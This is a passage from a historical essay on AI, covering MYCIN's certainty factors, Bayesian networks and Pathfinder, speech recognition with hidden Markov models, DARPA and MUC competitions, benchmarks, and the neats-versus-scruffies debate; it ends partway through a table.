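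That result is much weaker evidence for the certainty factors. In 1979 William Clancey and Gregory Cooper reran the same ten cases with every rule's factor rounded to a coarser scale. When they allowed only the values 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, MYCIN's list of likely organisms changed in three cases and its treatment in none. When they allowed only 0, 0.5 and 1, the list changed in nine cases but the treatment in only three. Most of MYCIN's chains of reasoning were short, a single rule often settled a question, and one drug can kill many kinds of bacteria. MYCIN's performance evidently depended mostly on the medical content of its rules, as the scruffies would have expected, so a different formula might have done just as well.

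### Probability in disguise

Shortliffe and Buchanan originally defined a certainty factor in terms of probability. It was the change that evidence made in the probability of a hypothesis, divided by the largest possible change in the same direction.

Adams pointed out in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* (1976) that ranking hypotheses by certainty factor can put them in the wrong order. Suppose evidence raises one hypothesis from 80% to 90% and another from 20% to 80%. The first is still more probable, but its certainty factor is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, while the second's is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. Shortliffe had found many of the same problems. He outlined five alternative models in an internal memo of January 1976, but the group never adopted the one he favored, largely because MYCIN was already performing so well.

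In *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985), Stanford researcher David Heckerman identified a further inconsistency. Under the original definition of certainty factors, the order of the evidence can change the result. If a hypothesis has a probability of 40%, evidence with a factor of 0.7 raises it to 82%, and evidence with a factor of −0.5 then halves it to 41%. In the opposite order, the probability falls to 20% and then rises to 76%. MYCIN's formula gives the same answer in either order, so it couldn't be combining certainty factors as originally defined.

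Heckerman then showed that the formula can be interpreted as multiplying likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence by how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. If a positive certainty factor means 1 − 1/L, where L is the likelihood ratio, then factors of 0.6 and 0.5 correspond to ratios of 2.5 and 2. Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, the ratios of independent pieces of evidence are multiplied, which gives 5. The corresponding factor is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8, which is also MYCIN's answer.

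The formula was therefore Bayes' theorem with the unstated assumption that pieces of evidence are independent of each other once we know whether the hypothesis is true. Heckerman also showed that this assumption generally can't hold when there are three or more competing diagnoses, and MYCIN often had many more.

MYCIN's developers knew that related evidence was a problem, and Shortliffe told rule writers in his thesis to put it into a single rule. But related evidence is easy to miss. In a 1976 memo, Clancey described three rules he had written for deciding whether to carry an umbrella. A forecast with a 20% chance of rain counted 0.1 for rain, many clouds counted 0.1, and summer counted −0.9. On a cloudy summer day with that forecast, the method MYCIN then used gave −0.71, while Clancey's belief was about 0.5, because he took clouds and forecasts of rain much more seriously in summer. He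 had read Shortliffe's warnings several times but hadn't fully understood them until he tried this example.

### Counting the same evidence twice

A more common mistake occurs when two findings have the same cause. Suppose that half of the patients with certain symptoms have a blood infection. The lab takes one blood sample from each patient and runs two tests on it. The sample contains bacteria for 80% of infected patients and, because of skin contamination, for 20% of the others. Each test is positive 90% of the time if the sample contains bacteria and 15% of the time if it doesn't.

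The chance that one test is positive is:

- for an infected patient, 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.75
- for an uninfected patient, 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.30

The likelihood ratio is 0.75/0.30 = 2.5, so the rule that infers infection from a positive test should have a certainty factor of 0.6. If both tests are positive, MYCIN's formula gives 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.84. That corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 6.25, which raises the probability of infection from 50% to 86%.

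That is too high, because a contaminated sample would probably make both tests positive. The second result mostly confirms that the sample contains bacteria, which the first had already made likely, but the formula counts it as new evidence about the patient.

A careful expert could write a separate rule for when two tests are both positive. But ten related findings can occur in 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 combinations of one or more, and the expert would have to consider what each combination means.

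### Why AI researchers had avoided probability

In principle, a complete probability table solves this problem. It lists the probability of every combination of the variables' values, and a program can work out any other probability by adding entries. But a table for n yes-or-no variables needs 2ⁿ − 1 numbers (the probabilities add up to 1, so the last one follows from the rest). For 30 variables, that is more than a billion numbers. McCarthy and Hayes had written in 1969 that people don't ordinarily have the information to assign numerical probabilities, and most AI researchers agreed that probability was impractical.

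Medical programs that did use Bayes' theorem usually avoided the huge table by assuming all findings were independent, which brought back the double counting. By the mid-1980s, researchers had proposed many other ways to represent uncertainty. According to Simon Parsons, the group that founded the conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 1985 felt the rest of the field wasn't considering probability fairly.

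Cheeseman's *In Defense of Probability* (1985) argued that all these alternatives were unnecessary and that "probability is all that is needed". He included default logic, a nonmonotonic logic, because he thought people could understand it better in terms of probability. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 birds can fly and that none of the ten ostriches among them can. The probability that a bird flies is 95%, but it drops to zero if the bird is an ostrich. A new fact can therefore overturn an expectation without special rules for exceptions.

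Logicists could reply that a 95% probability that a bird flies is not a conclusion. But a program that accepts "this bird flies" for each of 100 independently chosen birds will also conclude that all 100 fly, although the probability of that is only 0.6%. Cheeseman's approach avoids this mistake because the program never accepts the individual statements, but it then has to carry their probabilities through all its later reasoning.

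In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox published a theorem that offered a more general argument for probability. *A Framework for Comparing Alternative Formalisms for Plausible Reasoning* (Horvitz, Heckerman and Langlotz, 1986) brought it to the attention of AI researchers. The theorem assumes, roughly, that a single number measures belief in a statement, that this number determines belief in the statement's denial, and that belief in "A and B" depends only on belief in A and belief in B given A. Together with some technical conditions, these assumptions imply that the numbers follow the laws of probability, apart from a possible change of scale.

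Supporters of rival methods could reject the first assumption. In the Dempster–Shafer theory, belief in a statement and belief in its denial can add up to less than 1, with the rest left uncommitted. This distinguishes a coin that someone has tossed thousands of times from one that nobody has examined, while a probability of 50% for heads does not. Supporters of these methods therefore had to say which assumption they rejected, but the theorem didn't refute the methods. The theorem also didn't reduce the size of the table.

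### Pearl's graphs

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed a practical solution in a series of papers and in his 1988 book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*. He represented a problem as a Bayesian network, a graph with a node for each variable and arrows showing direct dependence. Each node has a small table of its probabilities for every combination of values of its parents, the nodes whose arrows point to it. Multiplying the matching entries from these tables gives the probability of any complete combination of values, so the network defines the full table of these probabilities without storing it.

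In the example, an arrow leads from infection to bacteria in the sample, and one arrow leads from there to each test. There is no arrow from infection to the tests, because infection affects them only through the sample. The program can now calculate the effect of two positive tests in two steps:

1. Each test is 0.9/0.15 = 6 times as likely to be positive if the sample contains bacteria. Once the contents of the sample are fixed, the tests are independent, so their ratios can be multiplied: 6 × 6 = 36.
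2. The sample is imperfect evidence of infection, which weakens this ratio to (0.8 × 36 + 0.2) / (0.2 × 36 + 0.8) = 29/8 = 3.625.

The probability of infection is therefore 3.625/4.625, or 78%. MYCIN's formula also multiplies, but it does so at the wrong node. The error grows with the number of tests:

| Positive tests on the sample | MYCIN's formula | Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 71% |
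| 2 | 86% | 78% |
| 5 | 99% | 80% |

Even a thousand tests couldn't raise the correct figure above 80%, because they would show only that the sample contains bacteria.

This network needs one number for infection and two for each of the other three nodes, or seven in all, while the full table needs 2⁴ − 1 = 15. The saving grows quickly as variables are added. If each of 30 yes-or-no variables has at most three parents, each needs at most 2³ = 8 numbers, so the network needs at most 240, while the full table needs more than a billion.

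A network also supports inference in any direction. The same tables give the probability that an infected patient will test positive, whereas a rule that infers infection from tests can't be run backward. If somebody adds a node for a dirty needle, with an arrow to bacteria in the sample, evidence of a dirty needle automatically makes the positive tests a weaker sign of infection. In MYCIN, a doctor had to foresee such cases and write rules for contaminants.

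Pearl's graphs kept much of what had made rules attractive, because an expert could still describe one small part of the problem at a time. But the missing arrows now showed which independence assumptions the expert was making, so other people could question them.

### Pathfinder

MYCIN gave researchers a reason to think the choice of method hardly mattered, and some argued this at each of the first three uncertainty workshops. Heckerman had seen evidence against this view while building Pathfinder, a program that diagnosed lymph node diseases from tissue viewed under a microscope. His group first used a method inspired by Dempster–Shafer theory, and their expert, the pathologist Bharat Nathwani, thought it worked fairly well. They then switched to Bayes' theorem without telling him. After a few cases he asked, "What did you do to the program? This is fantastic!"

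Heckerman tested this more carefully in *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (1988). He compared three methods that used the same probabilities from Nathwani:

- **Simple Bayes** applies Bayes' theorem and assumes that the findings are independent for patients with any given disease.
- **Odds-likelihood** considers each disease separately and also assumes that the findings are independent among patients who don't have it. This is closely related to MYCIN's method.
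- **Naive Dempster–Shafer**, the group's original method, takes the probability of a disease given each single finding and combines these numbers with a + b(1 − a).

The researchers randomly selected 26 cases, each with a different diagnosis, from those that other pathologists had sent to Nathwani. A resident recorded what was visible under the microscope. Nathwani then rated each method's list of probabilities from 0 to 10, without being told which method had produced it. The researchers excluded two cases because the recorded findings confused him and two of the methods gave every disease a probability of zero.

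Heckerman also estimated how much the mistakes would matter to a patient. Nathwani judged how bad it would be to have one disease and be diagnosed with another, and Heckerman converted his answers into micromorts, or one-in-a-million chances of death. The last column shows how much more harm the diagnoses would cause, on average, than the best diagnosis available from the same findings, according to Nathwani's probabilities.

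| Method | Average rating | Best diagnosis chosen (of 24) | Added harm (micromorts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Bayes | 8.52 | 17 | 831 |
| Odds-likelihood | 7.33 | 17 | 831 |
| Naive Dempster–Shafer | 0.03 | 12 | 10,587 |

The third method was clearly the worst, and using it instead of simple Bayes was like accepting an additional 1% risk of death. It couldn't count evidence against a disease, so a finding that ruled a disease out left that disease's score unchanged. The result shows that a bad method can ruin good expert knowledge. It doesn't discredit MYCIN, which did have negative factors, or Dempster–Shafer theory, which Heckerman admitted the group had applied crudely.

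The difference between the first two methods is less certain. The harm was the same with both, and the difference in ratings could be due to chance. Still, there is a general reason to expect a difference. Suppose that three diseases are equally likely at first, and that a type of finding occurs in 80% of patients with the first disease, 60% with the second and 20% with the third. After ten such findings, simple Bayes gives the first disease a probability of 95%. Odds-likelihood gives it only 57%, because each finding also counts as evidence for the second disease, where it is more common than the average for the other two.

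In five of the 24 cases, Nathwani preferred odds-likelihood to simple Bayes, apparently because simple Bayes had counted related findings twice and produced overconfident results, even though the group had already merged the most obviously related features. *A Combination of Cutset Conditioning with Clique-Tree Propagation in the Pathfinder System* (1990) describes a later version of Pathfinder that represented the remaining dependencies in a Bayesian network, with one node for 63 diseases and more than 100 nodes for features. For most features, this version could calculate the probabilities of all the diseases in less than a second, according to Heckerman's book *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (1991).

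Nathwani both supplied the probabilities and judged the results, and Heckerman warned against extending those results to other subjects. Certainty factors didn't disappear at once. *The Certainty-Factor Model*, an encyclopedia article, reports that they had become the standard way to handle uncertainty in rule-based systems. But researchers who wanted to keep them now had to explain why they preferred a special case of probability whose assumptions were usually false.

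### What the networks could not do

Pathfinder was fast partly because two diseases rarely occur in the same part of a lymph node, so the program could assume that exactly one was present and consider only 63 possibilities. Allowing any combination of these diseases would have raised the number to 2⁶³, or about nine quintillion. Pearl had an efficient method for networks with at most one path between any two nodes, but many real problems don't fit such networks. In 1990 Cooper, who had helped to test MYCIN's certainty factors, proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard in general. Like Chapman's planning theorems, this result doesn't rule out methods that work well on many practical problems.

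The early networks also needed a lot of knowledge engineering. Even if each of 100 features had only two values and depended only on the disease, a network with 63 diseases would need 6,300 probabilities for the features and another 62 for the diseases. Experts had to supply most of these numbers, as well as the variables and arrows, and people are often poor judges of probability. However, a probability has a definite meaning, so people can check it against patient records. A program can also estimate it from data, as speech researchers were already doing with hidden Markov models. Some of MYCIN's certainty factors also came from published statistics. But according to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, most of them mixed probability with harms and benefits, such as the danger of leaving an organism untreated, so counting cases could not show whether they were right.

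Logicists had a different objection, which faster computers and better data wouldn't answer. McCarthy and Hayes had complained in 1969 that it was unclear how to attach probabilities to statements containing "all" and "some". An ordinary Bayesian network has a fixed list of variables, so it can't express a general fact such as "anyone who shares a room with an infected patient is at risk". For a hospital with 100 patients, someone would have to add a variable for each of the 4,950 pairs who might share a room, and more when another patient arrives. First-order logic can state the rule for all of them in one sentence. Later researchers developed languages that combine logic and probability, so that a person can write a general rule once and attach a probability to it. To answer a question, though, a program often has to expand the rule into a large network of particular people and rooms, where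 inference can again be too slow.

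## How did statistics and shared tests take over speech and language research?

Pathfinder's probabilities came from one pathologist's judgment. Speech researchers later calculated probabilities from recordings, but most of them, like nearly everyone else in AI, began with hand-built knowledge. In 1971 ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency (later renamed DARPA), started a five-year program to build computers that could understand speech.

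A study committee gave all the contractors the same target for 1976. A program had to accept connected speech from many cooperative speakers in a quiet room, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and a very restricted grammar and subject. It had to understand more than 90% of sentences, and could take a few times as long as the speech lasted on a computer that ran 100 million instructions a second.

### Hearsay-II and Harpy

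Carnegie Mellon University built two of the programs, which answered spoken questions about a collection of AI abstracts. Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues describe both in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*. Hearsay-II consists of about a dozen independent programs called knowledge sources, each with its own specialty, such as syllables or grammar. They communicate only through a "blackboard", a shared store of hypotheses about pieces of sound, syllables, words and phrases. A new hypothesis can trigger other knowledge sources, and a scheduler runs whichever waiting action looks most useful. This design is fairly close to Minsky's idea of a mind, with many different parts and something to choose among them.

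Hearsay-II handled the question "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?", which lasted 2.25 seconds, roughly as follows:

1. One knowledge source cuts the signal into segments and compares each with 98 speech sounds.
2. Others group the segments into likely syllables and look up words that contain them, which gives about 50 candidates for each syllable.
3. Others join neighboring words into promising phrases and check their grammar.
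4. The program extends the best phrases. It predicts ten words that could come before "by Feigenbaum and Feldman", rejects five because they don't fit the sound, and gives "any" the highest rating.
5. It has already found the phrase "are any", so it joins the two phrases into a complete sentence.
6. It tries rivals such as "are Reddy cited by", and accepts the sentence when none of them looks promising.

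In one experiment, Hearsay-II's scheduler cut the system's error rate from 48% to 29% and its running time by more than half.

Harpy used much of the same knowledge in a very different way. Before any recognition began, a separate program spent 13 hours compiling the grammar, the pronunciation of every word, and the rules for how words run together into a single network of 15,000 nodes. Each node stood for a piece of sound, and each path from start to finish was a sentence that the grammar allowed. Harpy went through the recording one segment at a time, kept the best path to each node, and dropped every path whose score fell too far behind the best one's. This method, called beam search, keeps many paths when the sound is unclear and few when it is clear. Harpy typically checked only about 3% of the nodes.

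| Program | Built by | Possible next words (average) | Sentences misunderstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Carnegie Mellon | 33 | 5% |
| Hearsay-II | Carnegie Mellon | 33 | 9% |
| Hearsay-II, harder grammar | Carnegie Mellon | 46 | 26% |
| HWIM | Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN) | 196 | 56% |
| SDC | System Development Corporation | 105 | 76% |

Only Harpy clearly met the target. Erman and colleagues gave three reasons why it beat their own program, Hearsay-II. Harpy was efficient enough to keep doubtful paths for longer, so it was less likely to discard the right one. It had better rules for the boundaries between words, which they considered an accident of history. Its builders had also tested and tuned it much more, partly because each run took little computing time. They expected Harpy's design to have trouble with tasks that needed more complex kinds of knowledge.

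Harpy was not especially neat, since people wrote its grammar and pronunciations by hand and its builders set the cutoff for dropping paths by trial and error. But its single uniform network and simple search had beaten a system of specialist modules on the same test sentences. HWIM combined its ratings with Bayes' theorem and still misunderstood more than half of its sentences, so using probability did not guarantee success. The other contractors had used different tasks, speakers and grammars, which made it nearly impossible to tell whose methods were better.

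### The hidden Markov model

The idea for Harpy's single network came partly from Dragon, a program that James Baker finished at Carnegie Mellon in 1975. Dragon treated speech as a hidden Markov model, a probability model in which an unseen sequence of states produces the observed data. Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM was developing the same approach, and wanted to rely much less on a restricted grammar and subject than ARPA's contractors did.

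Jelinek, who came from information theory, treated speech as a message that has passed through a noisy channel. The program has the sound and wants the most probable words. By Bayes' theorem:

P(words | sound) = P(sound | words) × P(words) / P(sound)

The recording is the same whichever words the program considers, so the program can ignore P(sound) and choose the words that maximize **P(sound | words) × P(words)**. The first factor is how likely those words are to produce the recorded sound, and the second is how likely someone is to say them.

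A hidden Markov model supplies these numbers from two sets of probabilities: the probability that each state leads to any given state, and the probability that each state produces any given sound. In a real recognizer, a word is a chain of several states, and a state can lead back to itself to allow for slow speech. The example below uses one state per word for simplicity.

Suppose someone has said "the" and then three unclear words. The first is "ship" or "sheep", the second "sank" or "sang", and the third "fast" or "last". The program has these probabilities:

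| Word | Probability of the sound, given the word | Probability of the word, given the one before |
|---|---|---|
| ship | 0.3 | 0.02 after "the" |
| sheep | 0.6 | 0.02 after "the" |
| sank | 0.5 | 0.10 after "ship", 0.01 after "sheep" |
| sang | 0.4 | 0.005 after "ship", 0.01 after "sheep" |
| fast | 0.5 | 0.05 after "sank", 0.02 after "sang" |
| last | 0.3 | 0.02 after "sank", 0.04 after "sang" |

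The program multiplies the probabilities along each path, and for each word it keeps only the best path that leads there. In millionths, the scores are:

- **First word.** "Ship" scores 6,000 and "sheep" 12,000.
- **Second word.** "Sank" scores 6,000 × 0.10 × 0.5 = 300 after "ship" but only 60 after "sheep", so the program keeps "ship sank". "Sang" scores 12 after "ship" and 48 after "sheep", so it keeps "sheep sang".
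- **Third word.** "Fast" scores 300 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 7.5 after "ship sank" and about 0.5 after "sheep sang". "Last" scores 1.8 and about 0.6.

The answer is "the ship sank fast". A program that chose each word before moving on would have picked "sheep", which sounded more likely at first.

The program can safely discard the other paths because the model assumes that the next word depends only on the current one. Whatever follows "sank" will multiply the scores of "ship sank" and "sheep sank" by the same amount, so "sheep sank" can never overtake "ship sank". With 1,000 possible words in each of ten positions, there are 10³⁰ sequences, but the search needs only about nine million comparisons.

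The assumption that each word depends only on the one before it is false. In "the sheep that the farmer bought last week sang", the verb "sang" depends on "sheep", much earlier in the sentence. IBM's models used the two previous words, which helped but did not solve this problem. The assumption was still useful because it let a program learn its probabilities from data.

### Learning the numbers from data

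Word probabilities can be estimated by counting. If "ship" occurs 200 times in a collection of text and "sank" follows it 20 times, the estimate for "sank" after "ship" is 0.10. A pair that never occurs in the collection gets zero, even if it is good English. This is a serious problem for three-word sequences. In 1983 Lalit Bahl, Jelinek and Robert Mercer reported that 23% of the three-word sequences in a further set of patents had not occurred in the 1.5 million words of patents they had already counted. They therefore combined the three-word estimates with estimates from pairs and single words, which are less specific but more reliable.

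Sounds are harder to count, because nobody has marked where each state begins and ends in a recording. Leonard Baum and colleagues had worked out a solution in the 1960s. The program starts with rough guesses for the probabilities and uses them to calculate how likely each state is at each moment. A moment with a 70% chance of belonging to the first sound in "ship" counts as 0.7 of an example of that sound. The program calculates new probabilities from the totals and repeats the process. Each round makes the recordings at least as probable as before, though the program can settle on a solution that isn't the best one.

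Statistical training replaced much of the work of knowledge engineering. People still had to choose the states, provide a pronunciation dictionary and transcribe recordings, but no expert had to specify how strongly a certain hiss indicates an "s". Jelinek is famous for a remark to the effect that his recognizer improved whenever he fired a linguist, and Mercer made a similar point when he said that there is no data like more data.

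Programmers could also apply the same mathematics to written text. To label words as nouns, verbs and so on, they could treat the labels as hidden states and the words as their output. The word "can" is usually a verb, but after "the", labeling it a noun scores higher. In 1988 Kenneth Church of Bell Labs published a program of this kind that labeled at least 95% of words correctly.

Mercer and others at IBM then applied Jelinek's formula to translation. They treated a French sentence as an English one that a noisy channel had garbled, and looked for the English that maximizes P(French | English) × P(English). The program learned from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which publishes them in both languages. In a first test in 1990, it translated about half of 73 short sentences acceptably. The program used only statistics about which words tended to occur together, so it would have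 had no principled way to decide who feared violence in Winograd's sentence about the councilmen. But it could translate many sentences that didn't require knowledge of their subject.

### DARPA's competitions

Good results at IBM did not persuade everyone. John Makhoul, who worked on hidden Markov models at BBN, recalled that linguists had dismissed them as "dumb engineering". Koch and Peterson (2024) interviewed him and 44 other people for *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, a history of how AI researchers came to judge their work. The history also draws on archives and about 90,000 papers from 14 leading conferences.

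Koch and Peterson trace the change to funding. In its early decades, DARPA gave large grants to a few famous laboratories and asked for little in return. Speech research had a particularly bad reputation. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, had compared its appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. So in 1985, when program manager Allen Sears wanted to fund it again on a small budget, he proposed a competition. Every team would run its program on the same recordings, which none of them had heard before. The team whose program transcribed the most words correctly would get the grant, and all the teams would have to share their methods.

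The usual score in such tests is the number of wrong, missing and extra words, divided by the number of words spoken. If the speaker says "the ship sank fast" and the program writes "the sheep sank", it makes two errors in four words, which is a score of 50%. The score is crude, since mistaking "ship" for "sheep" counts no more than leaving out "the". But anyone can calculate it, and a researcher can't dispute it by appealing to a theory of language.

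Charles Wayne of DARPA organized the first competition in 1987, between a hidden Markov model from BBN and a rule-based program from Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon. According to Koch and Peterson, BBN won narrowly, to everyone's surprise, and won decisively the next year against more competitors. Part of this history comes from people who ran or won the competitions, but other evidence supports it. By 1988 Kai-Fu Lee, a student in Reddy's own group, had used hidden Markov models to build Sphinx, a very successful recognizer.

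### What AI papers looked like without shared tests

Most of AI in 1990 had nothing comparable. Cohen surveyed 150 papers from that year's national conference, recording each paper's aim and how its authors tried to convince the reader. He called a paper model-centered if it presented formal models or algorithms, and system-centered if it presented a whole program or its architecture. Eight papers did both and one did neither. He associated the two groups with the neat and scruffy styles, respectively.

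| | Model-centered | System-centered |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 104 | 37 |
| Analyzed the work in some way | 79% | 43% |
| Demonstrated performance, among papers that described a set of trials | 91% | 36% |
| Had a hypothesis, follow-up, or negative or unexpected result | 22% | 11% |

Cohen complained that 76% of the model-centered papers gave only abstract examples, like the Yale shooting problem, or none at all. Only four of these papers put their technique into a larger system, so readers could not tell whether the results would matter outside the abstract problem.

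Cohen was harsher on the system-centered papers. They typically showed that a program did something nobody had doubted was possible. A demonstration doesn't explain why a program works, when it will fail, or whether another design would do better. Lenat and Feigenbaum had urged researchers to build programs that could surprise them, but Cohen replied that researchers must expect something before they can be surprised. Just two of the 37 papers stated a hypothesis that could turn out false in an interesting way. He wanted researchers to use models to predict how their systems would behave, and then test those predictions.

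Only one person read the papers, and nobody tested whether another reader would have sorted them the same way. Still, a few doubtful cases could not explain the largest differences. Only 24 of the 150 papers compared the performance of different techniques, at a time when making such comparisons was becoming a condition of funding in speech research.

### Lehnert and the car bombs

Shared tests did not automatically favor statistics. In 1991 fifteen groups entered the third Message Understanding Conference, a government-sponsored competition in extracting facts from news stories about terrorism in Latin America. A team led by Wendy Lehnert of the University of Massachusetts earned the highest combined score. Lehnert had studied in Schank's group at Yale and helped build SAM, the program that applied scripts to restaurant stories.

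In *Cognition, Computers, and Car Bombs*, Lehnert acknowledges that when the group first presented SAM in 1975, it had one script and only the words it needed for two or three stories. Nobody had tested it on any questions except the ones in the demonstration, and the group had worded the stories to avoid its weaknesses. As a student, she heard that programs had to handle simple cases first and that making them robust could wait. She later told her own students the same, but grew increasingly uneasy as she noticed that nobody was making the programs robust.

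Each group in the competition got 1,300 sample stories to develop its program, then had to run it on 100 new ones without human help. For each relevant incident, the program filled in a form with slots for details such as the date, type of attack, perpetrators, targets, weapon and injuries. A scoring program compared the forms with answers that people had prepared. It measured recall, the share of the available facts that the program found, and precision, the share of its answers that were correct.

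The Massachusetts program analyzed sentences with CIRCUS, which had no grammar of English sentences and skipped whatever its dictionary gave it no reason to look at. Lehnert, Cardie and colleagues, in *University of Massachusetts*, explain how it handled a report on an attack in Peru:

1. The first sentence says that terrorists "bombed the embassies" of China and the Soviet Union. "Bombed" is a trigger word, and its dictionary entry creates a structure for a bombing with slots for an actor and a target.
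2. The entry says that the actor should be the subject of the verb and a person or organization, and that the target should be a physical object after the verb. "Terrorists" and "embassies" fit, so they fill the slots.
3. The next sentence says that the bombs caused damage but no injuries. "Bombs" and "injuries" trigger two more structures, but CIRCUS misses the damage because it can't tell whether "damage" is a noun or a verb.
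4. The third sentence says that a car bomb exploded in front of the Chinese embassy in Lima. Hand-written rules merge all these structures into one incident because their dates and places are compatible.

These slots and expectations closely resemble those in Schank's conceptual dependency programs. Lehnert took the result as hard evidence for Schank's old claim that full grammatical analysis of sentences was irrelevant. A colleague asked whether she had won because her system was the best or because her group had worked harder, and she couldn't say. The group had worked 2.25 person-years on the system, about twice the average, and the graduate students never wanted to build anything like it again.

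Building the dictionary alone had taken about 1,500 hours. For the next competition, in 1992, Lehnert's student Ellen Riloff supplied a program, AutoSlog, that generated possible dictionary entries from the sample stories. It used a sentence in which armed men "robbed a businessman" to generate an entry marking the object of "robbed" as the victim of a robbery. Many entries were bad, so a first-year student reviewed all 1,356 and removed the bad ones in less than eight hours. The new dictionary performed 95% as well as the hand-made one.

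Lehnert prints a program's results for one story from 1992, about two bombings in El Salvador. The answer key had 52 items. The program got 31 right and 2 partly right, which count half each, so its recall was 32/52, or 62%. It gave 42 answers, so its precision was 32/42, or 76%. Eight of the about ten points it lost on precision came from one mistake, a form for a third incident that wasn't in the key. Without that form, its precision would have been 94%.

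In another story, the program recorded "the killing of two birds" as a murder because it had no entry for birds and took the word for a name. Lehnert thought it understood terrorism about as well as SAM had understood restaurants, but it could handle real sentences that its builders had never seen. In her view, the group was still fitting its program to examples, as it had with SAM, but now to a very large number of them, and she did not credit a new theory of language for the program's new ability.

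The result also persuaded rivals. SRI, long a center of the logic-based approach, had entered a system that analyzed grammar in detail and reasoned to the best explanation of a text. For 1992 its researchers discarded most of this and in about a month built FASTUS, which did about as well as Lehnert's new version. In *SRI International*, Hobbs, Appelt and colleagues describe FASTUS as a finite-state automaton, a simple machine that moves from one state to another as it reads. They distinguish extracting information from understanding a text, since only a fraction of the text matters for extraction. Two of the paper's five authors, Jerry Hobbs and David Israel, had taken part in the debate over logicism, Israel as one of McDermott's critics. Lehnert had almost never seen established researchers change course like this at ordinary conferences.

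A scruffy program won the 1991 competition, and its success led logicists to simplify their own programs. The competition also gave every group 1,300 examples, and AutoSlog showed that a program could learn from them with little human effort. Organizers of a shared test have to collect data to score the entries, and researchers can use more data of the same kind for training. I think this training data helped statistical methods as much as the scores did.

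### From competitions to benchmarks

A similar change happened in machine learning, where researchers had held their own workshops since 1981. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) says that David Aha, then a graduate student, put a collection of datasets online in the late 1980s so that people could compare learning programs on the same problems. The textbook adds that machine learning then began to look like pattern recognition again, the subject that AI's international conference had excluded in 1971.

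The modern form of the shared test is the benchmark, which *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) defines as having a prediction task, a dataset with separate parts for training and evaluation, a score, and a public ranking. Without this separation, a program could get a perfect score by memorizing the answers, which is roughly how SAM's first demonstration worked.

A ranking can still mislead. Suppose two programs are both right 90% of the time in the long run, and each takes a test of 1,000 questions. By chance alone, their scores will differ by a percentage point or more nearly half the time. *Position* (2026) argues that the field should value ideas over small gains in score. It cites studies in which random variation between training runs was larger than the reported improvement, and others in which the winner depended mostly on the choice of test.

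Koch and Peterson mainly criticize benchmarks for narrowing the field. When a paper needs a record score to get published, the safest plan is to make a small improvement to the current top-scoring method. Methods get no credit for being easier to explain or for needing less data or electricity. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of such criticisms, repeats this one. Koch and Peterson's count of papers partly fits their criticism. Publications on neural networks rose sharply in 2013, while those on rival methods stopped growing and so became a shrinking share of the total.

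But the timing makes it hard to attribute the narrowing to benchmarks alone. Benchmarks had spread through speech, language and vision research by the 1990s, and for about twenty years several quite different methods competed on them, including Bayesian networks, decision trees and neural networks. Koch and Peterson acknowledge this and attribute part of the change to bigger datasets, faster chips and the companies that could pay for both. They also note that papers in those years often included a learning curve, a graph of how accurate a program becomes as it gets more examples. This worked against narrowing, because a program with a lower final score could still win by needing less data.

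## In what sense did the neats win?

By the mid-1990s, statistical methods and shared tests had changed much of AI. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig described this as a "sea change" in *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), which became the field's standard textbook. They added in a note that some people, whom they didn't name, characterized it as a victory of the neats over the scruffies.

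Russell and Norvig defined neats as researchers who want AI theories grounded in mathematical rigor, and scruffies as those who would rather try many ideas, write some programs and see what seems to work. They considered both approaches important. They took the shift toward neatness as a sign that the field had become stable and mature, but left open whether a new scruffy idea would disrupt that stability.

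The second edition, published in 2003, only repeated the note from the first, though some accounts date the claim to that year. In the main text, however, the "sea change" became a "revolution" under the heading "AI becomes a science". A year later, in a new edition of her history *Machines Who Think*, Pamela McCorduck wrote that AI enjoyed a "Neat hegemony" of people who thought machine intelligence was "best expressed in logical, even mathematical terms". In the textbook's 2020 edition, Russell and Norvig replaced the note's closing remark with the suggestion that deep learning, which uses large neural networks, "may represent a resurgence of the scruffies". They had only reported the neats' victory as other people's opinion, and the new sentence hardly retracts it, though some readers concluded that the two had changed their minds.

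### What had changed

In the 2003 edition, Russell and Norvig write that researchers had come to build on existing theories more often than they proposed new ones, to base claims on theorems or hard experimental evidence instead of intuition, and to show that their work mattered for real applications instead of toy examples.

The neats of the 1970s would have welcomed the first change and the theorems. But experimental evidence is closer to the scruffies' standard of running the program, applied much more strictly than they had applied it. The move away from toy examples went against the neats' habits, as Cohen's survey had shown.

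The textbook's main example is speech recognition, where hidden Markov models had replaced a variety of fragile, improvised designs. Russell and Norvig attribute the models' success to their basis in rigorous mathematical theory and to their training on a large collection of real speech. A logicist in 1975 would have given only the first reason.

The book's contents don't suggest a victory for a single formal theory either. In a notice of the first edition, Devika Subramanian of Cornell University lists logic, decision theory, control theory, economics, probability, statistics and information theory among the subjects the book draws on. Its unifying goal is an agent that acts well in its environment, and different kinds of mathematics can serve that goal.

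### Which neats?

Most neats of 1975 were logicians, and McCarthy and Hayes had dismissed numerical probabilities as impractical. The researchers who prevailed twenty years later mostly used probability or optimization, and many estimated the numbers in their models from data. The table compares seven approaches on the questions that the labels "neat" and "scruffy" combine. One of these questions has changed. Researchers in the 1970s argued over whether to write knowledge as statements or as procedures, but by 1995 they were asking whether people should write it at all.

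| Approach | One method or many? | Knowledge written or learned? | Proof or test? | Human psychology or performance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
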